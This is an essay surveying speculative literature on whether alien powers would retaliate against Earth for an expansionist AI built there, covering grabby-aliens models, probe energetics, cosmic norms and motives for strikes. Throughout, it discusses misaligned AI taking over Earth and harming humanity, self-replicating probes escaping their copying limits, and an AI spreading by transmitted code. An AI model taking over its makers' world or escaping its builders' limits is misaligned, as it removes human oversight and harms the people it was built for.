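# Would an expansionist AI built by humans provoke retaliation against Earth?

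## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Most work on the dangers of artificial intelligence is about what a powerful AI outside human control would do to people on Earth. A much smaller literature, spread over astronomy papers, philosophy drafts and forum posts, is about how anyone else in the universe might react to such an AI, and whether their reaction would harm humanity.

Suppose an AI built on Earth launches probes toward the nearest stars. Each probe lands on a moon or an asteroid, mines it, builds copies of itself and sends them onward. An older civilization notices that star after star is changing and traces the change back to the Sun. It might do nothing, or it might choose containment, which means stopping the expansion at a boundary without destroying its source. It might also choose retaliation, a harmful response to something already done, and target Earth. Any people still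 living there would then suffer for the actions of a machine that humans had built and perhaps lost control of long before. Nobody has found a civilization beyond Earth, so every conclusion about this case depends on the assumption that one exists.

### Superintelligence, probes and the Fermi question

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking and planning. A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with what its makers wanted or would endorse. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, so it turns everything within reach into paperclips or factories for them. Such an AI would have reason to expand beyond Earth even if it hated no one, because matter and energy help with almost any open-ended goal and most of both lies beyond Earth.

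An expansionist (or "grabby") AI or civilization spreads through space, takes over the resources it reaches and keeps others from using them. This is separate from misalignment, since a misaligned AI might not expand at all, and an obedient one might strip other planets because its owners told it to. Turchin (2018), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, argues that a wave of machines spreading from Earth would endanger other civilizations whether or not the AI behind it was friendly to humans. Misalignment matters to the argument mainly because it could lead to expansion that no one on Earth chose.

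Engineers call the machines in the opening case self-replicating probes, or von Neumann probes, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied machines that copy themselves. Copying makes them powerful. If every probe builds two more, 37 rounds turn a single probe into more than a hundred billion, roughly one for each star in the Milky Way. Launching a probe also takes relatively little energy. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, considers a 10-kilogram probe travelling at one hundredth of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which a large power station produces in half a day. At that speed a probe needs around 10 million years to cross the Galaxy's disk of 100,000 light-years. A real expansion would also keep stopping to mine and build, but even if the stops made the journey ten times longer, it would take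 about one per cent of the Galaxy's roughly 10-billion-year age.

If crossing the Galaxy takes so little of its history, why does nobody see any aliens? This is the Fermi question, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. Ivliev traces its modern form to Michael Hart and Frank Tipler. Hart argued in 1975 that if old civilizations capable of interstellar travel were common, their absence from Earth would need explaining. Tipler added self-reproducing probes in 1980 and concluded that intelligent aliens probably do not exist. Turchin sorts the proposed answers into three groups: humans are alone in the observable universe, humans have not observed the aliens yet, or the aliens are already here. If the first answer is right, no one within the observable universe could retaliate. Retaliation is possible under the other two. Under the second, the older civilization is far away and the AI would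 run into it late in its expansion, while under the third it is close enough to see the first launch.

### Why an expanding AI would meet others: the grabby aliens model

The economist Robin Hanson and three co-authors made the best-known attempt to put numbers on such meetings in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021). The paper calls aliens "loud" if they expand fast, last long and visibly change the regions they hold, and "quiet" otherwise. An expansionist civilization that leaves no visible marks therefore counts as quiet. The paper's "grabby" civilizations are an idealized version of the loud kind. They all expand in every direction at the same speed, and none dies out unless another grabby civilization displaces it.

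The model was first meant to explain why humans seem to have appeared so early in the universe's history. Most stars will outlive the Sun, some by a factor of thousands. If advanced life has to pass through several very improbable steps, most of it should appear on long-lived planets in the far future. Grabby civilizations would explain why humans are early, because they eventually fill the universe, and new civilizations can only arise before that happens.

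The model has three free parameters. Two of them govern when grabby civilizations appear. As long as no other grabby civilization has already taken a given place, the chance that one has arisen there by time *t* after the Big Bang is

(*t* / *k*)^*n*

where *n* reflects the number of hard steps and *k* is a constant that sets the timescale. The power makes time matter enormously: with *n* = 6, doubling the time available multiplies the chance by 64. The third parameter is the expansion speed, *s*.

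Hanson and colleagues estimate each parameter from something humans can observe. For *n* they use the timing of major events in Earth's history, which gives a middle value of 6 and a plausible range of 3 to 12. For *k* they treat today as a typical date for a grabby civilization to arise, because humanity might give rise to one within about ten million years. For *s* they use the fact that we see no such civilizations in the sky. A slowly expanding civilization would appear as a patch much larger than the full moon, whereas the frontier of a fast one arrives soon after its first light, so few observers see it before it reaches them. Speeds below about a third of light speed fit the observations badly, and they settle on more than half.

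Under those assumptions, grabby civilizations eventually meet, because they arise at random throughout space and none stops expanding while empty space remains. Hanson and colleagues estimate that such civilizations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, in regions whose light has not reached Earth, and that humanity's descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. With *n* = 6 and expansion at half the speed of light, the middle half of outcomes runs from 488 million to 2.2 billion years, and there is a one per cent chance of a meeting within 19 million years. With *n* = 12 and expansion at three quarters of light speed, the middle half runs from 188 million to 882 million years. The expansion speed, which all the civilizations share, has little effect on these dates, because halving it also halves the average distance between neighbours.

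None of this requires most civilizations to want to expand. Moore (2022), in a review under the same title, points out that explanations of the silence based on alien behaviour need every civilization to behave alike, so they fail if even one wants to spread. *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens*, an online dialogue, applies this point to a grabby superintelligence from Earth and describes its meeting with other civilizations as "just a matter of when". That is a fair summary of the model but too strong as a claim about the world, because the model's parameters were fitted on the assumption that grabby aliens exist, and the fit cannot establish that they do.

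This model falls short of predicting retaliation in two further ways. First, Hanson and colleagues make no assumption about what happens when frontiers meet, so the parties might fight or keep a peaceful border. Second, the neighbour need not be older or stronger. In the simulations, the earliest civilizations tend to hold the largest volumes and the late ones fill the spaces between them, and an AI from Earth could be either. The model therefore gives a reason to expect neighbours at a frontier very far from Earth, but no reason to expect them to be superior.

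### Bostrom's cosmic host

The idea of a superior comes from a different line of thought. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) uses "cosmic host" for the entity or entities "whose preferences and concordats dominate at the largest scale", where the cosmos includes everything that exists. The host's members might be galactic civilizations, superintelligences, beings who run simulations, or gods. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, for three main reasons.

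One reason to think other advanced civilizations exist is the simulation argument. If advanced civilizations run vast numbers of simulated histories containing minds like ours, then most such minds live in simulations, and people on Earth should take seriously the possibility that they do too. If they do, at least one simulator exists. Another reason is the size of the universe. If space is open or flat, uniform on large scales and does not loop back on itself, it is infinite, and an infinite universe holds infinitely many advanced civilizations however rare they are. A finite but immense universe could support much the same conclusion. The last reason is the multiverse. Some theories of cosmic inflation predict enormous numbers of other universes, and string theory seems to allow for them. Bostrom is less sure about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, on which reality keeps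 branching, because the branches that contain other civilizations might deserve very little weight.

He is far more cautious about whether the observable universe contains other civilizations. It is large enough to, but he calls it "very far from certain" that it does, and arguably not even likely.

The retaliation argument needs someone able to act on Earth or on its AI. A civilization outside the observable universe has received no light from Earth and can send nothing here. Bostrom allows for regions that no member of the host can physically reach. A host member could influence such a region only indirectly, by predicting how someone there will behave and adjusting what it does in its own region, where the other party also has interests. By contrast, a simulator has physical access to everything in the simulation, though it may have reasons not to intervene. So one could accept that a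 host probably exists and still think it improbable that anything out there could attack the Solar System.

Established powers are older, technologically mature civilizations or AIs that already hold or influence regions of space. The retaliation argument is about watchers, the established powers that can observe Earth or its expansion and are in a position to respond.

Bostrom also supplies the idea of a cosmic norm, a standard of conduct that established powers expect one another to keep, much as states expect one another to observe the Geneva Conventions. He thinks humans would have moral reasons to respect such norms and also prudential ones, because what happens to us may depend on whether we do. He does not predict an attack, but he remarks that the host may not welcome an "antagonistic or quarrelsome" superintelligence. He also suggests that the host may want humanity to build a superintelligence,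 provided that it turns out cooperative.

### The six premises

The idea of an attack comes from other writers. Well before the present concern with AI, *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) surveyed ways that contact with aliens could go well or badly. In one scenario, aliens who value civilizations in general come to see a rapidly expanding one as a danger to the rest and destroy it early, while they still easily can. This is a preventive strike, an attack on a party that might become dangerous but has not yet attacked, and its target is humanity itself.

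*Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats an AI, rather than humanity itself, as the threat. It argues that if hidden aliens are already observing Earth, they are unlikely to let humans create a paperclip maximizer that could consume the galaxy, and might stop it by peaceful means or by "total annihilation". *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the AI itself would risk "costly retaliation or exclusion" if it treated its human makers badly and others found out. The argument therefore has to settle, among other things, whether humanity would be grouped with the AI or counted among its victims.

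The full argument has six premises. In the fifth, "successors" means human descendants, colonies, and human-made minds other than the offending AI.

1. Watchers exist.
2. The AI's conduct would count, for them, as provocation.
3. They would want to respond.
4. They could do so: the response would arrive and succeed.
5. The response would fall on Earth, the AI's civilization of origin, or on humanity's successors.
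6. This would add a loss that would not have occurred anyway.

Premises 1 and 4 are empirical and depend on astronomy, physics and engineering, though there is little evidence about them at present. Premises 2 and 3 concern motives and norms, so they depend on guesses about minds that no one has met. Premise 5 mixes the two kinds. Watchers might blame humans for the AI they made, or they might use a weapon too crude to hit the AI without also hitting the people living around it, in which case blame matters little. Premise 6 is an empirical comparison between two futures. If the AI has already killed everyone on Earth and left no successors, a strike on the Solar System a million years later does humanity no further harm.

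The argument has six premises and fails if any one of them is false. If, for illustration, each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true would be about 26 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it would be less than 2 per cent. A small probability could still matter if the loss were large enough, so premise 6 deserves as much care as premise 1. It is best to assume that watchers exist and examine how much of the rest follows.

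The opposing view, the backstop argument, starts from the same condition. If older powers are watching and able to punish a runaway AI, they could also stop it, which would limit the harm it can do. On this view, their presence makes an alignment failure less disastrous for the universe as a whole, and perhaps for Earth.

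## What would count as provocation

If watchers exist, whether an AI from Earth would provoke them depends on what they object to. Writers have suggested four possibilities: taking resources that others want or protect, becoming able to do harm, attacking someone, and breaking a norm that has nothing to do with anyone's safety. An AI could do one of these without doing the others. For example, a probe might mine a lifeless moon without hurting anyone, and an AI that never leaves Earth could still offend a civilization that cares how AIs treat the people who built them.

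### Taking resources

In *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015), the physicist S. Jay Olson models civilizations that spread between galaxies and gives two reasons why one might choose to expand as fast as it can. Once its technology reaches the limits of physics, only more matter and energy can increase its abilities. And because the universe's expansion is accelerating, matter keeps moving out of reach, so a civilization that waits can collect less of it. Olson adds that expansion could also start without anyone choosing it, if someone switches on a self-improving AI with a crude goal such as "maximize performance" and it finds no reason to stop at the edge of its solar system or galaxy.

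Olson's *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2017) suggests that accidents with badly designed superintelligences could be among the largest observable phenomena in the universe, even if most advanced species had given up worldly ambition. Nobody has observed such an accident, but if Olson is right, an old civilization might recognise one from Earth as a familiar kind of event.

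In Olson's model, an expansion from Earth would take at most a modest share of the volume an older neighbour would otherwise have held, and the newcomer would lose far more of its own. The model assumes that both sides spread at the same speed and that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. If two civilizations are 3 billion light-years apart and the younger sets out when it sees the older one's expansion begin, then at half the speed of light the older one gets about 83 per cent of the volume it would have held alone, and the younger about 35 per cent. At nine tenths of light speed, the figures are 96 and 6 per cent.

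Whether the elder would see that slice as stolen depends on what it thought it owned. If arriving first confers ownership, a newcomer that fills empty galaxies has taken nothing from anyone. But some civilizations might claim more than they occupy, so a probe that found a galaxy empty could not conclude that no one would object to its being settled. Ivliev lists the aestivation hypothesis, which holds that advanced civilizations lie dormant until the universe is colder and computing is more efficient. Critics dispute its thermodynamics, but if it were true, matter that looks unused could have been set aside for later use. *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Borisenko, 2026) suggests that established civilizations might also leave some habitable planets empty so that new intelligent species can evolve there and supply knowledge available nowhere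 else.

The AI's own goals also affect how much it takes. Bostrom contrasts resource-hungry goals with resource-satiable ones, which limited resources can mostly fulfil. His example is a choice between one galaxy for certain and a 1 per cent chance of 100 galaxies. The expected number of galaxies is one either way, so an AI that values every galaxy equally has no preference. Bostrom thinks humans would much rather take the certain galaxy, because it would meet most of their needs. An AI with similar preferences could leave the other 99 to others and lose little. He suggests that a new AI's cooperativeness, which depends partly on how satiable its goals are, may matter more to the cosmic host than what the goals are about. It may also be technically easier to build an AI with a highly satiable goal than one fully aligned with human wishes.

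Limiting an AI's ambitions helps less if it also wants to be sure of keeping what it has. An AI content with one galaxy might still occupy the neighbouring ones as a buffer.

### Being able to do harm

Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, which applies Cold War thinking about nuclear deterrence to conflict between the stars, points out that a fast spacecraft is a weapon whatever its builders intended. The kinetic energy of an object with mass *m* moving at speed *v* is

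*E* = (γ − 1)*mc*², where γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

and *c* is the speed of light. Take a 1,000-kilogram probe at half the speed of light. Here γ is about 1.155 and *mc*² is about 9 × 10¹⁹ joules, so *E* is 0.155 times that, or roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁹ joules. A gigaton of TNT releases 4.184 × 10¹⁸ joules, which makes the probe worth about 3.3 gigatons.

| Speed of a 1,000 kg object | Energy in gigatons of TNT, from Korhonen |
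|---|---|
| 0.1*c* | 0.107 |
| 0.5*c* | 3.33 |
| 0.99*c* | 130.8 |

For comparison, the largest nuclear weapon ever exploded yielded between 0.05 and 0.06 gigatons, and Korhonen puts the world's nuclear stockpile at 6.5 gigatons. A one-tonne probe therefore carries about twice the energy of the largest bomb at a tenth of light speed, and about half the energy of the stockpile at half light speed. The grabby aliens model requires frontiers that move at least half as fast as light. If the model correctly describes the AI's expansion, every tonne the AI sends out is a weapon with at least as much energy as the faster probe.

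A probe designed to stop must shed this energy before it arrives, but until it starts braking, it looks the same as an attack to anyone in its path. Korhonen roughly estimates that sensors as good as the Hubble Space Telescope's would detect a large fusion-powered probe approaching at 0.12*c* only 12 to 24 hours before impact.

Korhonen thinks the mere ability to do this would most worry a civilization confined to a single planetary system, since one hit could ruin it. A civilization spread over many stars has much less to fear from any one probe. Capability alone is therefore a weaker provocation to the established powers than to their more fragile neighbours, unless the powers have chosen to protect those neighbours.

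If capability alone counts as provocation, human starships would qualify even without an AI. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* suggests that distant observers could already notice humanity's rapid growth, because greenhouse gases are changing the spectrum of light from Earth's atmosphere. A superintelligence would speed up expansion, and could turn a worrying trend into a fleet before anyone far away had time to respond.

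### Attacking, with or without a ship

An attack is the clearest provocation, although the two sides may disagree about whether one took place. Korhonen imagines a human probe that flies past a star that looked uninhabited and accidentally damages a civilization that had been keeping quiet there, perhaps out of fear. That civilization strikes back to prevent the further attacks it expects.

An AI could also attack by radio, without launching anything. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* argues that a misaligned AI would spread fastest this way. The AI would transmit code or building instructions, and any civilization that followed them would end up running a copy of it, which would then take over. *The Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Possibility of Finding Alien AI* (2018) describes the same kind of attack on humans and calls it a "SETI-attack", after the search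 for extraterrestrial intelligence. The message would describe a computer, supply a program for it and offer some bait. The program would then turn the receiving planet into another transmitter. The attack can work only if someone is listening and the starting program is small enough to send.

Such an attack also requires the victim to run unknown code. A civilization with long experience of other civilizations seems less likely to do this than a young one, so the watchers best able to punish the attack may be the least likely to run the code. They could still object to the attempt or to its effect on others.

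A friendly message could cause the same alarm. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, argue that nobody can make a complex message safe with certainty. A compressed message comes with a decompression program, and reading the message means running billions of a stranger's instructions. They therefore advise humans to transmit plain text, pictures and music, but no code. Writers disagree about how dangerous incoming messages are. Hippke and Learned think the risk is very small and strongly encourage reading any message that arrives. *The Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Possibility of Finding Alien AI* gives reasons why a high proportion of signals may be dangerous, and the essay on warning aliens argues that humans should normally avoid alien signals. Garrett (2026), in *Beyond the Beacon*, considers running code that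 nobody understands a speculative danger, and is more concerned that people would misread a harmless signal and act on the mistake.

One of Hippke and Learned's examples of a message humans might receive professes friendship and offers a galactic library in the form of an AI. If a well-meaning superintelligence on Earth sent aliens a copy of itself as a librarian or an ambassador, they would be receiving just what a hostile one would send.

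### Breaking a norm

Some conduct might provoke watchers even if it doesn't threaten them. The essay on warning aliens proposes that aliens should treat an AI more favourably if it has treated its creators well. Under that rule, an AI that killed or neglected humanity would have given offence before it launched anything. Bostrom suggests that cosmic norms might also cover how people develop superintelligence, including their methods and attitudes, in which case humans could be the offenders.

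A rule can hold because it is a norm or because one party dominates the others. A norm, in the strict sense, lasts because each party would respond if another broke it, as when two navies of similar strength leave each other's fishing boats alone. This requires the parties to have roughly comparable power. Under domination, one party is so strong that it can impose a rule on the rest while losing almost nothing, as when an empire forbids a village to build boats.

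Whether a rule is a shared norm or is imposed by a dominant power affects who takes offence when it is broken and how well a newcomer could foresee that. Breaking a norm can anger parties who lost nothing by it, because each of them relies on everyone else to follow the norm. Under domination, provocation is whatever the strongest party happens to dislike, and a newcomer couldn't work that out by considering what would suit everybody. It would be hard to tell the two apart from Earth, since even a genuine norm among ten old powers would look like an order to a weak newcomer. One clue would be whether the old powers accept the same restrictions themselves.

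A newcomer could break a norm it had no way of knowing, just as a tourist can break a traffic law without having heard of it, though it might not deserve blame. Courts mostly refuse to accept ignorance of the law as an excuse because they assume people can find out what the law says. Bostrom compares humanity to a guest who should follow the house rules and to an immigrant who should obey the law, but a guest can ask the host and an immigrant can look up the statutes. Bostrom accepts that humans often do not know what cosmic norms require, and expects a superintelligence to be better at working them out. If so, the AI would have less of an excuse than its makers.

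The makers might not have been told the rules. *Counting on Beauty* (2008) discusses a proposed *Lex Galactica*, under which advanced aliens keep out of the affairs of less advanced species. Such a rule would leave newcomers ignorant of all the others. Borisenko instead expects established civilizations to run laser beacons for newcomers, try to bring newcomers' behaviour into line with the prevailing ethics, and perhaps send them statistics on how young civilizations fail. One failure Borisenko describes is a young civilization wrongly concluding that it is alone and expanding carelessly. This account rests on reasoning about what would be economical and stable, and no observations support it so far.

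Distance also limits teaching. *Counting on Beauty* estimated in 2008 that signs of human technology could have traveled no more than about 70 light-years, so a reply could have reached Earth by then only from within about 35 light-years.

Any civilization that others can hurt has reason to want them not to attack it or seize what it is using, and a newcomer can work that out before meeting anyone. It would have much more trouble guessing which empty planets others want left alone. Ignorance is therefore a fairly good excuse for an AI that mines a planet another civilization was preserving, but a poor one for an AI that attacks its neighbours.

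### An expansion that might not provoke

Ivliev's 10-kilogram probe is part of a plan the paper calls "quiet expansion", which aims to spread backups, archives and instruments. A civilization launches about one probe a year, sending one to each of about 10,000 star systems within 100 light-years. Each successful probe builds two or three more from local material, and within a few million years there are between a million and a billion of them. Local audits limit the copying, and the civilization keeps the authority to shut down any probe. The probes can settle on airless bodies and observe living worlds without landing.

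Such an expansion would take little that anyone else wanted, and its probes would be weak weapons. At 1% of light speed, each would have the kinetic energy of about 11 kilotons of TNT, about 1/300,000 that of Korhonen's one-tonne object at half light speed.

The controls are less reassuring, because a shutdown order would take a century to reach a probe 100 light-years away and could take tens of thousands of years to cross the Galaxy. In practice, the only limits are those the builders wrote into the first probes, and they hold only as long as every copy is accurate. Borisenko counts self-replicating probes as hostile and expects established civilizations to destroy them. A civilization that took that view might act before learning whether these probes were well audited. Ivliev's probes would also be hard to detect, and whoever found one might wonder why it had been hidden.

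### Misalignment and expansion are different properties

Quiet expansion is something that a well-behaved AI might do for its makers. They might equally well ask for something much louder.

| | Expansionist | Restrained |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned** | People want as many settled worlds as possible, so the AI claims every star system it can reach before anyone else does. | People want a safe home and some backups, so the AI sends out a few small probes that avoid living worlds. |
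| **Misaligned** | A paperclip maximizer converts one star system after another. | An AI takes over Earth, runs it as a garden of its own design and has no interest in anything farther away. |

The obedient settler and the paperclip maximizer would look much alike to a neighbour. Bostrom's view that human values are fairly satiable gives some reason to hope that people would not ask for the whole Galaxy, but the people giving the orders may not have typical values. The gardener would be a disaster for everyone on Earth but might never provoke anyone else, unless the watchers care how an AI treats its creators.

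The two properties may still usually go together. Bostrom reasons that if alignment failures tend to produce AIs with competing, resource-hungry goals, the cosmic host might prefer humans to solve alignment. He also considers the possibility that alignment failures almost always produce the same resource-hungry goal, on Earth and elsewhere. If most of the host's members came from such failures, they might prefer humans to fail too, because the new AI would share their goal.

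## Why established powers might respond, and in what way

A power that objects to what an AI from Earth is doing may still leave it alone. Acting across interstellar distances is slow, and a problem a thousand light-years away is not urgent. If the power does respond, it has at least five options, which would affect people on Earth very differently.

Besides retaliation, a preventive strike and containment, an established power could choose exclusion or persuasion. Exclusion means refusing to trade with the newcomer, share knowledge with it or admit it to agreements among older powers. Persuasion means getting the newcomer to change its behaviour willingly, by argument, by example or by offering something in return. A power could do either without being able to attack the newcomer.

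The likely response depends on what the power wants. A power that fears runaway machines will act differently from one enforcing a rule, and some motives would lead a power to respond even to an AI that had never left Earth.

### Fear of machines that copy themselves

Self-defence against self-replicating probes is the oldest of these motives, and it grew out of an argument about why nobody has found any. Tipler's case that humans are alone assumed that such probes could fill the Galaxy in about 300 million years. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 in "The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence". As Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) recounts, they objected that Tipler's conclusion gave humanity an implausibly special place in the universe. They suggested instead that the probes are missing because a sensible civilization would never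 build one.

According to a summary on LessWrong, *Fermi paradox paper touching on FAI*, Sagan and Newman feared that copying errors might produce a probe that wiped out its makers' home world, or one that escaped every limit on its reproduction and turned all the matter in the galaxy into more probes. Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* adds that they expected the probes to endanger any other species they met, which would concern an established power watching them spread.

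*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes growth to about 10⁴⁷ probes over 150 generations, or roughly a million years, which is slightly more than a doubling per generation. The figure illustrates where unchecked doubling leads and is not a realistic estimate of their number, since taking apart every star in the Milky Way would yield only about a milligram of material per probe. Heavier probes barely change the outcome. With Ivliev's 10-kilogram design, the stars would run out after about 133 doublings, whereas reaching 10⁴⁷ probes takes 156.

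An established power could reason that in any large population of self-copying machines, some copy will eventually lose its limits and outbreed the rest, and that once it has spread widely, stopping it may be impossible. It should therefore destroy replicators early, no matter who built them or why. Sagan and Newman's argument was narrower and concerned a civilization's decision not to build such machines itself, which *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) calls "voluntary refrainment". Stopping others from building them goes further, but the same fear supports it. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* does go further. It lists self-replicating machines among the threats that could ruin a galaxy-wide civilization and treats preventing them as essential to that civilization's survival.

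The extreme case comes from Fred Saberhagen's *Berserker* science fiction series, begun in 1963, in which self-replicating machines left over from an ancient war try to kill all living things. Writers on the Fermi question have borrowed the name for the hypothesis that we detect no other civilizations because machines like these destroyed them. A watcher might fear that a probe from Earth would become a berserker. The watcher could also be a berserker itself, in which case it would attack even if unprovoked.

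*Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) objects that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan. It also doubts that mutant probes could easily hunt down normal ones, since both would have the same top speed. *Prospect of von Neumann probes and the implications for the Sagan–Tipler debate* describes a proposed safeguard that would give probes an equivalent of the Hayflick limit, the number of times a human cell can divide. Ivliev expects that an AI capable of strategy would regard uncontrolled copying as a major risk.

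A limit on copying helps only while it works. If each probe builds two more and copying stops after ten rounds, the last generation has 1,024 probes. But if one probe's counter breaks, its descendants can keep copying, and they could eventually make up nearly all the probes in existence. A distant power that sees the probes copying themselves can't inspect their design, so it has to decide whether to trust a limit built by strangers.

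An established power that wanted to stop the probes from copying themselves would attack them wherever it found them, but it would have a reason to attack Earth only if factories there kept launching new ones.

### Removing a rival early

A power might also fear the newcomer itself. Lane (2025), in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, starts from the premise that staying alive and acquiring resources would help almost any agent, whatever its other goals. An advanced civilization could make nearly any material thing at home, so Lane thinks it would mainly want information from others. Under this dual-goals hypothesis, a civilization would seek both safety and information, so it would regard Earth as a possible threat and as a place worth studying.

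The concern with safety leads Lane to the dark forest hypothesis, named after a Liu Cixin novel in which every civilization hides and shoots at any other it finds. The reasoning has three premises. Distance and difference make it hard for civilizations to understand or trust one another. Technology can advance so fast that a harmless planet suddenly becomes dangerous. And whoever strikes first may win outright, because the victim may not know that the attacker exists. If all three are true, a civilization that fears being struck has a reason to strike first. Lane cites a game-theoretic analysis in which attacking without warning is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player does better by changing only its own strategy. But a game can have several equilibria, so this does not show that civilizations would end up in that one.

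Lane thinks advanced AI would make the fear of sudden progress much worse. A civilization 100 light-years away that picked up today's signals would learn that humans have a violent history, have put weapons in space and are developing AI. Because those signals would be a century old, it might well assume that Earth was already a threat.

In Lane's account, an established power would wait before acting against a young civilization, because a living civilization keeps producing ideas, technologies and art that nobody could work out from theory. A power acting only out of fear would destroy such civilizations as soon as it found them. Telescopes miss a great deal and cannot stop anyone, so the power would send self-replicating probes to watch from nearby. A probe near Earth would collect what it could and act once the danger outweighed the value of the information. Lane calls this action "termination",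 meaning whatever removes the threat. It need not involve extinction, and wrecking every advanced chip factory might be enough.

Waiting makes sense only if the power can still end the threat quickly later. A superintelligence would increase the danger and might also find and disable the probe, so the power would have reason to act shortly before humans built one, even if the AI would have behaved perfectly well. Solving alignment would give Earth little protection, because the power would be worried about the AI's capabilities. Its response would be a preventive strike rather than retaliation, since the AI would not yet have done anything.

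A strike might also reveal the attacker to an older and stronger hunter. Lane accepts this and concludes that the strategy would appeal most to a civilization that believed it was among the first in its region, while later ones might prefer to hide. But a civilization can hardly be certain that nobody older is watching, so even the first might hesitate. It could lower the risk by using local probes that gave no clue to where they came from.

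Lane doubts that the possibility of trade would make a neighbour worth more alive than dead, because shipping goods between stars would cost more than making them at home, and a spy can collect information without paying for it. If Lane is right, exclusion from trade would not be much of a penalty either.

### Ruling quietly

Lane's power tolerates Earth as long as Earth is useful. In the quiet expansionist model, a power might instead tolerate young civilizations as a standing policy. Quiet expansionists spread as widely as the grabby civilizations of Hanson and colleagues, but they make no clearly visible changes to the regions they hold, and they let life arise there. They step in only to stop a young civilization from rivalling them in technology and power.

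We can only guess why a power would take over a galaxy and then leave it looking empty. It might be hiding from someone stronger, or it might want to study young civilizations without disturbing them. It might keep its presence thin and evenly spread because large, rich colonies tend to break away from the centre. Or several powers might have agreed to restraint as a truce, much as states leave international waters alone partly because a coalition would undo any attempt to seize them. The case for quiet powers requires only one of these guesses to be true.

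A more serious difficulty is that quietness seems to require everyone to agree, because a single faction that started consuming stars would be visible across the universe. A quiet majority might be able to chase down a small group of rebels, much as a large state can usually prevent a few revolutionaries from founding their own. If the earliest civilization in a region were quiet, it could also impose silence on everyone who came later, perhaps across a billion light-years. That would remove the need for agreement, but silence would then depend on domination by one power rather than on a shared norm.

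Quiet powers might also end up with less territory than loud ones. Capturing most of a star's energy changes how the star looks from far away, so a civilization that wants to stay hidden has less energy to spend on travel, and louder civilizations could expand faster. But quiet civilizations might instead have the advantage, because building structures around stars uses resources that could have gone to scouts. If both kinds can travel at close to the speed of light, being loud gains them nothing. A loud power would not have left the Solar System untouched, so if loud civilizations usually claim the most territory, any established power is probably far away, and an AI from Earth would meet it at a distant frontier.

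Humanity's existence may be evidence for quiet powers. Grabby civilizations prevent new observers from arising in their territory and quiet ones do not, so a universe with more quiet powers contains more observers in humanity's position. Some theories of how to reason from one's own existence count this as evidence that quiet powers exist. Those theories are contested, and the comparison leaves out other possibilities, such as that nobody can travel between stars.

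Containment would suit a quiet power best. The power could leave humans alone at home and stop the AI at the edge of the Solar System, or disable it before it got that far. But if a hostile AI broke through, the power would have less reason to stay hidden or to leave resources unused, and it might stop letting new life arise. Those changes would harm species that had never heard of Earth.

### A rule with gentle enforcement

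In the 2021 essay *UFOs*, Hanson also describes aliens who hold a similar rule but would rather not use force. Hanson offers this as one scenario in which the presence of aliens near Earth could make scientific sense, without claiming that it is true. The aliens' motives in this scenario are relevant here whatever explains the UFO sightings.

In this scenario, life begins extremely rarely, perhaps once in a million galaxies. A rock carrying simple life from its first planet drifts into the crowded cluster where the Sun and thousands of other stars are forming. Life spreads from one young star system to the next before the stars move apart. One of Earth's sibling planets develops a civilization millions of years before Earth does, and its members search for the other siblings. Hanson uses this scenario to explain how aliens could be close to Earth in a universe that otherwise looks dead. It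 also means that a single civilization arose first and could control the rest.

That civilization has left the Galaxy looking natural, so Hanson supposes that a strong central government forbids mass expansion, colonization and the dismantling of planets and stars. The government might want to preserve the environment, keep everyone within reach of its regulators, or protect its own position. An expansionist AI from Earth would break this ban with its first large project.

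Hanson's aliens want humans to obey the rule against expansion willingly. They are reluctant to kill or enslave anyone, and they value something about humanity that their interference would spoil. They therefore persuade through status. Social animals tend to copy those who rank above them, so the aliens let humans glimpse their abilities, do no harm, and wait for humans to admire and imitate them. They do not explain themselves, because explanations invite questions and some answers would offend people. A distant government could approve such a plan long in advance, and the plan leaves little to the judgment of local agents, who might otherwise side with humanity and start expanding themselves.

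A misaligned superintelligence would probably not care about status, so persuasion would have to work on humans before they build the AI. Humans are now moving much faster than a plan of this kind seems to allow for. If persuasion failed, the aliens could still use force. They are reluctant to use it against humans, but a paperclip maximizer may have nothing they want to preserve. Aliens with these motives might therefore be patient with humans but still destroy the AI, provided they could tell the two apart and attack the AI without hitting humans.

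### Protecting other civilizations

The powers discussed so far act for their own benefit. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* describes aliens who might destroy an expanding civilization to protect the rest. These aliens hold universalist ethics, which values a thing equally wherever it occurs. They care as much about a civilization on Earth as about their own, and would normally want it to survive.

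Suppose an established power believes there is a one in ten chance that an expansion from Earth will destroy 50 young civilizations. The expected loss is five civilizations, while destroying Earth's would mean losing one. A power that counted everyone equally could conclude that destroying Earth's civilization was the lesser harm, even if it were neither cruel nor frightened. Baum and colleagues think it would prefer humans to change their ways and would strike only if it doubted that they could. They don't estimate how likely this is.

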